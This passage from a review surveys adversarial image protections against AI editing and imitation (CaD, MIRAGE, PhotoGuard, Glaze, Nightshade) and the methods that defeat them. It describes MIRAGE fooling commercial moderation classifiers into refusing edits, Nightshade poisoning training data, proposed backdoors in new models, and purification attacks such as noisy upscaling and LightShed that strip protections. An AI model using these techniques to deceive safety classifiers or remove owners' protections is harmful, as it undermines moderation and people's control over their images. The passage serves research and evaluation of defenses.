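The "copies" often match the original poorly. A face-recognition network scored how closely the faces in the output matched those in the original, with 1 for an exact copy. With CaD on FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits averaged 0.33 and full-body pictures 0.27, compared with 0.91 and 0.78 for ordinary edits. The output evidently lacks both the requested edit and the original face, which may be acceptable to the image's owner.

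Another test supports the choice of direction, but only for the early layers. When the team minimized attention to the photograph in the layers that CaD uses, edit success fell only from 81.6 to 80.7 percent. DeContext also minimizes this attention, but in later layers, and it reduced success to 24.9 percent on the same pictures, so suppression can work if it is applied in the right layers.

CaD's stronger protection is also easier to see. On FLUX.1 Kontext, its perturbations had an LPIPS of 0.31 on portraits and 0.39 on full-body photographs, compared with 0.13 and 0.12 for PhotoGuard. Glaze's usual limit is 0.05, though LPIPS values from different setups are only roughly comparable. Protecting one picture took about 11 minutes on FLUX.1 Kontext, but CaD outperformed the other methods after about three minutes.

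Abdel Magid and colleagues tested each perturbation only on the editor they had used to compute it, so their results don't show whether a photograph protected against FLUX.1 Kontext is also safe from FIBO Edit.

### Closed editors and false refusals

The owner can't compute gradients for GPT-Image, Gemini or Grok because their developers don't release the weights. Estimating them from queries would take thousands of edits per picture. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore targets the moderation systems that check uploaded pictures before these services edit them. Its perturbation makes an ordinary photograph resemble forbidden content to the moderation system, so the service refuses to edit it whatever the instruction.

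This turns protection back into an attack on a classifier. Transfer is more likely here because different companies' moderation systems have to recognize roughly the same forbidden content, even if their generators have nothing in common. The team read the companies' usage policies and chose sexually explicit material as the target, represented by five images and three texts. They used PGD to bring the photograph closer to these targets in eight open models, most of them similar to CLIP. The optimization ran for 5,000 steps and took 15 minutes for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture. It included random crops, blur and compression, and compared both the whole picture and small sections with the targets.

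For comparison, the team computed earlier kinds of protection on FLUX.2 klein, a small open editor. The budget was 16/255 throughout, and the test used 148 pictures:

| Protection | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
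| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

The figures for MIRAGE are the shares of requests that the service refused, while those for the other methods are the shares of edits that a vision-language model judged to have failed. Editors also failed on about one in five unprotected pictures in the tests of CaD, so the perturbations may explain little of even the low failure rates. The refusals are harder to attribute to chance, because the services presumably refuse few unaltered photographs of this kind. They refused only 0 to 4.1 percent of requests when the pictures had been altered by a black-box attack on OpenAI's public moderation tool.

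Smaller budgets led to fewer refusals. On 48 photographs of people, a budget of 8/255 led to refusals in 89.6 percent of cases for GPT-Image, 75.0 percent for Gemini and 77.1 percent for Grok. At 4/255, the figures were 50.0, 16.7 and 22.9 percent.

MIRAGE works only as long as the provider's rules and filters suit it. With violent images as the target at 8/255, Gemini refused only 2.1 percent of the pictures, GPT-Image 33.3 percent and Grok 62.1 percent. Grok's behavior also changed noticeably between early and mid-June 2026, apparently because of an unannounced update. The published figures all come from June 10.

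Nasery and colleagues argue that companies would rather refuse too much than too little, because producing harmful images exposes them to lawsuits. But companies also want to stop people from disguising explicit pictures as harmless ones. If they harden their moderation to do so, MIRAGE may stop working, because perturbations computed on ordinary encoders transferred poorly to hardened ones in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*.

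A social network that screens uploads with a similar classifier could also block the protected photograph or flag the owner's account, a risk the team didn't test. MIRAGE has no effect on an editor that runs on the user's own computer without moderation. The team added a PhotoGuard term for one open editor and showed examples in which a single perturbation worked on both that editor and the closed services. However, the owner would have to know which open editor to include.

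### If developers offered the protection

Salman and colleagues recognized in 2023 that no perturbation would transfer perfectly to future models. They proposed that developers offer a service that would let people and websites protect pictures against the developers' own generators. When developers trained a new model, they would plant the old perturbations in it as backdoors, which are patterns that trigger a behavior learned in training. The new model would learn to spoil its edits of any picture containing such a perturbation, so pictures that were already protected would stay protected.

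When someone other than the developer creates the perturbation, the developer can train a new model that the perturbation doesn't affect, whether on purpose or by accident. Under the proposal, the developer creates the perturbation itself, so it can keep the protection working when it trains a new model. But the proposal gives it no reason to do so, because it would pay for the service and get an editor that fails on some of its customers' pictures. Salman's team therefore wrote that policy should "encourage—or compel" developers, users and hosting platforms to cooperate.

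Cooperation by one company would not be enough. If every developer had its own pattern, the owner would have to fit all of them into one small perturbation budget. The patterns would conflict in the same way that different views do in EOT, where perturbations get larger as the number of views grows. A common pattern would avoid this, but competing companies would have to agree on it and train every new model to respond to it.

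A cooperative company that runs a closed service could more simply check each upload for an agreed watermark and refuse to edit any image that has it. MIRAGE triggers this kind of check by deception. Adversarial perturbations are therefore useful mainly where the developer does not cooperate.

In an openly released model, a backdoor is harder to remove than a separate check because it is part of the weights. But users can train the model further, as people already do to adapt generators to new styles, and this might weaken the backdoor. They can also keep using a version from before the scheme or choose a model from a developer outside it. A law that binds developers can't change the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone can run those copies without a company checking the upload.

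## What remains after compression, resizing and purification

Even if an unauthorized user runs the exact generator that the protector planned for, the picture may have been altered before it reaches the generator. When Salman and colleagues introduced PhotoGuard, they warned that someone might undo the perturbation by cropping the photograph, rotating it or applying a filter. As a remedy, they pointed to research on robust adversarial examples, including the pictures printed by Kurakin's team and the turtle made by Athalye's team.

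In the study of printed pictures, blur, noise and JPEG compression did the most damage to adversarial images made with iterative methods. This is a concern for PhotoGuard, which uses an iterative method. Athalye's expectation over transformation (EOT) is a remedy, but it was designed for the distortions a camera introduces, not for deliberate attempts to remove the protection.

### Random processing and chosen processing

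Let harm(t(x + δ)) measure how badly an edit or imitation turns out after some processing t. EOT solves

choose δ to maximize the average over t of harm(t(x + δ))

A user who picks the processing creates a harder problem:

choose δ to maximize the minimum over t of harm(t(x + δ))

Suppose a perturbation survives nine out of ten kinds of processing. If a user picks one at random, the protection works 90 percent of the time, but it always fails against a user who tries all ten and keeps the best result. The protector also has to choose which transformations to defend against before publishing the image, while the user may apply one invented later.

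Protection that survives being photographed can therefore also survive processing that isn't meant to defeat it, such as a website's automatic compression. This is much weaker evidence that it will survive purification. *PREEMPT* (2026), a framework for testing protective methods, makes the same distinction. It tests protection against the edits that pictures are likely to undergo after release, and treats purification as a different problem because it comes from "informed adversaries".

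### Compression, resizing and reposting

Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein ran PhotoGuard's published software and compressed the protected photographs before editing them in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023). In one example, the prompt put a dog in heavy rain on muddy ground. With the encoder attack's perturbation in the photograph, the edit lost the original dog, and one paw seemed to merge with foam. After JPEG compression at a quality of 65 out of 100, the edit showed the original dog in the rain.

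Milder compression was often enough to defeat the protection. Stable edits returned between quality 95 and 85 for the encoder attack, and between 85 and 75 for the diffusion attack. A user might compress an image unintentionally, since some devices save screenshots as JPEG files. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, and the team didn't count how often the protection failed. The encoder attack also ran for 40 steps instead of the 200 in the PhotoGuard paper, so a longer run might have held up better.

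Rotating or flipping the photograph did not restore the edits, although Salman's team had warned that rotation could defeat the protection. Blurring did not restore them either, which complicates the usual explanation for JPEG's effect. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) attributes that effect to the loss of fine detail, but blurring removes fine detail too. Sandoval-Segura's team could not settle the question, because blurring also destroys content that the generator needs for a good edit.

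The same problem affects tests with very strong compression. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that the original Glaze evaluation used only three quality levels, all between 10 and 20. Compression this strong may spoil the imitation by itself, and evaluators may then wrongly credit the perturbation. They recommend also testing at quality levels between 65 and 95.

In later work, Hong and colleagues report that JPEG compression, cropping and resizing only slightly weakened their attack on inversion. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* also reports robust protection after noise, blur, compression and resizing, but its evidence relies on CLIP-IQA, an automatic estimate of picture quality that can't show whether a generated face still belongs to the right person.

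Glaze's developers say on their website that screenshots, cropping, resizing, compression, smoothing and added noise don't break its protection. They compare Glaze to a dimension of the artwork that AI models can see and people can't. *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness*, an outside study, tested version 2.1 with JPEG compression, scaling, blurring and sharpening, which social media platforms commonly apply, and asked people without artistic training to judge the results. It found that some of these transformations substantially reduced the protection. These tests are better evidence than the developers' analogy, although non-artists may accept imitations that an artist would reject.

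A picture that people download and repost goes through several such changes in a row. *PREEMPT* found that two methods with similar robustness to a single edit can weaken at different rates over a sequence of edits. It therefore recommends optimizing protection for whole sequences. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) focuses on resizing.

MIRAGE provides the best support for Salman's hope. It makes commercial services refuse to edit a photograph and, like EOT, includes random processing in its optimization. Nasery and colleagues found that JPEG compression at quality 50 had no effect on the protection. The lowest refusal rate under ordinary processing was 72 percent, for GPT-Image after the kind of cropping social networks use for previews.

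### Purification with a second model

The purifier is usually another diffusion model. DiffPure, which Weili Nie's group proposed in 2022 as a defense for classifiers, adds random noise to a picture and has the model remove it. The model reconstructs a normal-looking picture, so the perturbation tends to disappear with the noise. The picture also loses some real detail, and loses more when the noise is stronger.

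The user can purify a picture with one model and then edit it with another. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* examines this situation when the protector has optimized for one editor. Knowing the editor's weights then helps the protector much less. Many purifiers also work directly on pixels, and Xue and Chen had found such models hard to disrupt.

IMPRESS, from Bochuan Cao's group, was the first purification method aimed specifically at style protection. Glaze's developers objected that IMPRESS had been evaluated with automatic scores instead of human judges, and that it did poorly on contemporary artists, whose work barely appeared in the generator's training data. A larger user study later addressed both objections.

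### A user study of three style protections

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and version 1.1.1 of Glaze at their strongest settings. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists with varied styles. For each artist, they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures, using a standard public script, and then generated pictures for ten prompts.

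They compared ordinary training with four ways of getting around the protection. Three only process the pictures beforehand: adding random noise, DiffPure, and "noisy upscaling", which adds noise and then applies a diffusion model for enlarging pictures. The fourth, IMPRESS++, extends IMPRESS and needs access to the model's internals.

Five online workers compared each result with a picture from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. They chose the better-looking picture and, in a separate test, the one closer to the artist's style. The success rate is

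share of votes for the picture made from protected work

A rate of 50 percent means the workers couldn't tell the difference, and a rate near zero means the protection worked. Noisy upscaling reached a median of more than 40 percent against each of the three tools. It did about equally well on historical artists (42.2 percent) and contemporary ones (43.5 percent), so the earlier objection about little-known artists doesn't apply to it. IMPRESS++ offered no significant advantage despite its greater access.

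Random votes would push this measure toward 50 percent and make a protection look worse than it is. But three quarters of the votes would have to be random to raise a true rate of 10 percent to 40 percent, and the team had controls to filter out careless workers.

Hönig and colleagues also had human judges pick the best of the four results for each prompt. This "best-of-4" picture always beat the one made from unprotected work. The comparison favors the imitator, since the best of four equally good pictures would beat a fifth 80 percent of the time. But the advantage is realistic, because an imitator can look at several pictures and keep the best.

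Glaze did worse than its original evaluation had suggested, even when nobody tried to get around it. In that evaluation, about 6 percent of imitations from protected work succeeded, and about 4 percent of imitations from unprotected work failed. A judge should prefer the imitation from protected work only if it succeeded or the other one failed, so this should happen at most 6 + 4 = 10 percent of the time. In the new study, it happened 30 percent of the time. The team attributes most of the gap to differences between its training script and the Glaze developers' script in the software library, model and settings, none of which an artist can influence.

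The choice of judges may explain some of the gap, because artists rated Glaze in the original survey. Hönig's team also wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they contacted were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. The team argues that ordinary buyers' opinions matter too, since artists can lose commissions to imitations that satisfy buyers.

The protection varied a lot between artists. The imitator did worst with artists whose style the generator could barely imitate even from unprotected work. All five workers rejected some of the pictures made after noisy upscaling. Many of these showed no trace of the perturbation, but neither they nor the matching pictures made from unprotected work captured the artist's style.

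The developers of Mist and Glaze had both claimed that their tools were robust to similar processing, but small changes to their tests reversed the result. Mist's developers had tested DiffPure with an outdated, low-resolution model, and Glaze's had tested upscaling after JPEG compression rather than after adding noise.

### Glaze's response and later versions

Hönig's team informed the developers before publishing, and they responded with Glaze 2.1. In a note on the study, the Glaze team thanked the researchers and confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. (Hönig and colleagues had found that 2.0 did not protect against their methods.)

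The developers' technical defense is that the attack removes part of the artwork. The added noise forces the model to replace many original pixels with guesses, so removing more of Glaze also removes more of the style. They expect the attack to do the most damage to textured works, high-contrast works and faces. Works with flat colors and smooth surfaces are more vulnerable, as are styles that generators can already reproduce well, such as anime. This would explain some of the variation between artists, but a median above 40 percent shows that enough of the style often survives to satisfy the judges.

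Glaze's developers first tested the attack using their own version of it. After Hönig's team shared its code, the developers added results from the original version and acknowledged that it produced better pictures. They say that Glaze 2.1 protects more strongly than earlier versions, but describe its changes as short-term adjustments and planned a stronger update for later. They designed 2.1 with noisy upscaling in mind and tested it against that attack. This test is useful, but an informed attacker would know about 2.1 and adapt the attack to it.

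*BridgePure* (2024) comes closer to such a test. The opponent trains a purifier on five or ten pairs of original and protected artworks, then applies it to 20 other paintings protected with Glaze 2.1 or Mist. Glaze was set to high intensity and its slowest, most careful rendering. The paper argues that even a limited leak of such pairs can break a protection whose inner workings are secret. Glaze's developers keep the code closed to make adaptive attacks harder, but anyone who can run the program on a few of their own pictures can produce these pairs.

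Glaze 2.2 adds support for newer graphics cards on Windows, and its announcement mentions no change to the protection. The download page for Nightshade (2024) lists version 1.0.2, from April 2024, which fixes a fault on Macs. The page advises artists to apply Nightshade before Glaze, and not to post work with Nightshade alone if someone might imitate their style.

### LightShed

The protection tools are publicly available, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used them to produce a large set of pictures in both clean and protected versions. They then trained an autoencoder on these pairs to ignore a picture's content and reproduce only the perturbation.

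In the detector that Martin and colleagues describe, the autoencoder estimates a perturbation, δ̂, and the program computes the entropy of this estimate, a measure of how varied its values are. An untouched picture should give a nearly blank estimate with low entropy. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program flags the picture and subtracts the estimate from it. This works only if the perturbations have a regular structure that a network can learn, and the results suggest that those produced by current tools do.

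LightShed detected 99.98 percent of the Nightshade images in its developers' test and flagged none of the clean ones. A single model detected perturbations from several tools. Glaze and Nightshade together had almost nine million downloads by June 2025, according to the University of Cambridge.

Detection matters more for Nightshade than for Glaze, because a company that can detect poisoned pictures can leave them out of its training data. If a filter missed only 0.02 percent of poisoned pictures, people would have to post 500,000 of them to get 100 through, the number that corrupted one concept in Stable Diffusion XL. An artist who only wants to stay out of the training data might welcome such a filter, but LightShed also removes the perturbation, so the company can then train on the picture.

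The 99.98 percent figure may not hold for other pictures. In the small test by Martin's team, LightShed missed some of the Nightshade versions and flagged most of the pictures with plain random noise added. False alarms matter little to a company with millions of other pictures to train on, but they make a positive result poor evidence that a particular artist used a particular tool.

The researchers release LightShed's code only on request and only for research, but this restriction may not delay imitators for long. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can defeat a range of protections, without the paired training pictures that LightShed needs.

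### Protection designed for purification

A protector could try to include purification in the optimization, as EOT does with rotation or a change of light. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* explains why this is difficult. Write Pure for the purifier and θ for the weights that the user trains on its output. The protector would like to

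choose δ to maximize [minimum over θ of L_denoise(Pure(x + δ), θ)]

Finding the slopes would require backpropagation through every step of the purifier as well as the generator, which takes too much memory and time. The purifier's randomness is another obstacle. The team compared 400 purified copies of clean and protected pictures. The clean and protected originals differed far less from each other than the purified copies did among themselves, and the two groups became harder to separate as the purifier added more noise. A perturbation can't control such a random process precisely enough to be turned into a different perturbation that still works.

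The team's method, AntiPure, attacks the purifier itself:

choose δ to maximize the difference between Pure(x + δ) and x + δ

If an attack on the purifier succeeds, the user trains on a picture that the purifier has damaged, so personalization can learn the wrong thing even when it works perfectly. But purifiers are harder to attack than generators. They have no encoder to amplify small changes, and their weights stay fixed, so the protected picture can't corrupt them through training. They also start from a version of the picture with moderate noise added, which leaves its overall structure intact, so an attack can affect little more than the fine detail.

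One part of AntiPure's objective disturbs the high frequencies in small patches of the picture that the purifier predicts. Another part makes the purifier's output depend less on the timestep, so the purifier handles the steps wrongly. In the paper's tests, AntiPure distorted the final pictures more than earlier protections did after purification, and its protective changes were the least visible.

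The AntiPure paper describes its method as a diagnostic tool and a stress test, and says that it can't cause the structural damage that older methods cause when images aren't purified. The method aims to make imitation harder and the results easier to recognize. The tests used representative purifiers that weren't adapted to AntiPure. A user who knew about it could choose a purifier that handles fine detail differently, and success against the standard ones doesn't predict whether AntiPure would work against that one.

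*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) tests its single perturbation for all pictures against noisy upscaling and a version of DiffPure, which it describes as adaptive opponents. The perturbation did better against them than other universal perturbations. However, both purifiers process every picture the same way, whatever its protection, so this test is easier to pass than one with an opponent who studies the method.

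Nasery's team tested MIRAGE against four adaptive attacks designed for users with access to open image models. One lowered Gemini's refusal rate to under 80 percent. Another used a small open editor to clean the picture first, and GPT-Image then refused about 56 percent of requests, compared with 100 percent in the main test. EOT-style training therefore helped more against ordinary processing than against deliberate purification. Some protection remained, but a user can process a refused picture differently and send it again.

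*Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) instead makes purification detectable. Alongside the protective perturbation, it adds a hidden message that purification damages. A service can read the message and reject the picture if too many bits are wrong. This helps only if the service checks, and people who run a model on their own computer can skip the check. The service also needs a rule for pictures that never contained a message.

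In 2026, Kang and colleagues still listed it as an open question which protections resist strong purification such as noisy upscaling.

### The argument from the order of moves

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, had made a general argument against this kind of protection before the image generators arrived. Their subjects were Fawkes, which had more than 500,000 downloads, and LowKey. The argument has three premises:

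1. Once someone has copied a published picture, its perturbation can't change.
2. The person with the copy can try any later method on it.
3. A single method that works is enough.

The perturbation has to withstand every present and future method of defeating it, but the protector has to choose it before seeing most of them. In face recognition, the opponent doesn't even need to know about the protection, because waiting for ordinary progress in computer vision can be enough. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there will be no arms race, because the protector has only one chance to protect each picture.

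In reply to the first premise, Glaze's developers say that artists will update their tools and protect their pictures again. That works for new pictures, and against people who haven't yet downloaded the old ones. But the premise still holds for every copy already made. Hönig and colleagues point out that the earlier version may remain in an internet archive, and a few weakly protected works can make it much easier to imitate a style.

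Sandoval-Segura and colleagues support the second premise by arguing that a successful method must exist, because human vision already works despite the perturbation: people can look at a protected photograph and see what it shows. This doesn't mean that anyone can build such a method soon. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to make classifiers as robust as people and haven't succeeded.

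The user has an easier task than the developer of a robust classifier, though. The classifier has to withstand every perturbation within the budget, including those that an attacker computes after seeing its weights, while the user only has to deal with one that is already fixed. So purification can succeed against protected pictures even though it has not made classifiers safe from adaptive attackers. The JPEG study makes the same point about compression, which is a poor defense for a classifier because the attacker can take it into account.

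The third premise depends on what the user wants. One convincing fake photograph can be enough to harm someone. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because the same perturbation affects all of them, but the user can see each result and decide whether to continue. A user who wants to imitate a style can make as many imitations as they like once they have one working method. The premise fits Nightshade less well, because a company has to catch nearly all the poisoned pictures for a concept, and cleaning one picture doesn't help with the rest.

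The argument shows that a perturbation can't guarantee permanent protection. It doesn't show that a protection fails today, or how many people will make the effort to break it. Hönig and colleagues make the stronger claim that these tools were broken "from day one", because in their experiments the most successful ways of breaking them used techniques older than the tools.

### Effort, carelessness and false confidence

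People could already fake photographs with Photoshop, and Salman's team wanted to restore some of the effort that generators had removed. The team never promised a guarantee. On this view, a protection is worthwhile if breaking it takes more effort than most people will make. JPEG compression takes almost no effort, so the original PhotoGuard barely meets this standard. Noisy upscaling takes more work, but Hönig and colleagues believe that unskilled imitators could manage it. Training a purifier may take a lot of work, but once someone shares it, others only have to run it.

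Glaze's developers compare their tool to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful without being perfect. The comparison works for an artist's future pictures but is weaker for past ones, because an updated virus scanner can still clean its user's computer, while an updated Glaze can't change copies that other people have saved. The LightShed researchers hope to "co-evolve defenses" with the protection tools, but new defenses would have the same limit.

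A protection may still stop careless imitators who don't process the pictures at all. The studies of purification provide little evidence about them, because they test deliberate attempts to remove the protection. Hönig's result for ordinary training is more relevant. With Glaze and no countermeasure, judges preferred the imitation 30 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected without protection, so Glaze had some effect on a careless imitator, but far less than its original evaluation implied. A careless imitator may also weaken the protection by accident, since a screenshot or an upload may compress the picture. None of these studies measured how many real imitators do nothing, change the picture by accident or purify it deliberately, and the value of a weak protection depends mostly on those shares.

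The benefit also has to outweigh the drawbacks. The perturbation makes the artwork look slightly worse, and Hönig and colleagues warn that artists who trust it may publish work they would otherwise keep private. If an artist posts 40 unprotected pictures, each with a 10 percent chance of misuse, the expected number of misused pictures is 4. If a tool lowers the chance to 6 percent and the artist therefore posts 80 pictures, the expected number rises to 4.8.

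Glaze's developers answer that most artists understand the risks and see protection as a continuing effort. On their website, they tell artists that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and list IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks. But on the same page they assure artists that compression and resizing don't break it, and an artist who believes that has less reason to withhold work.
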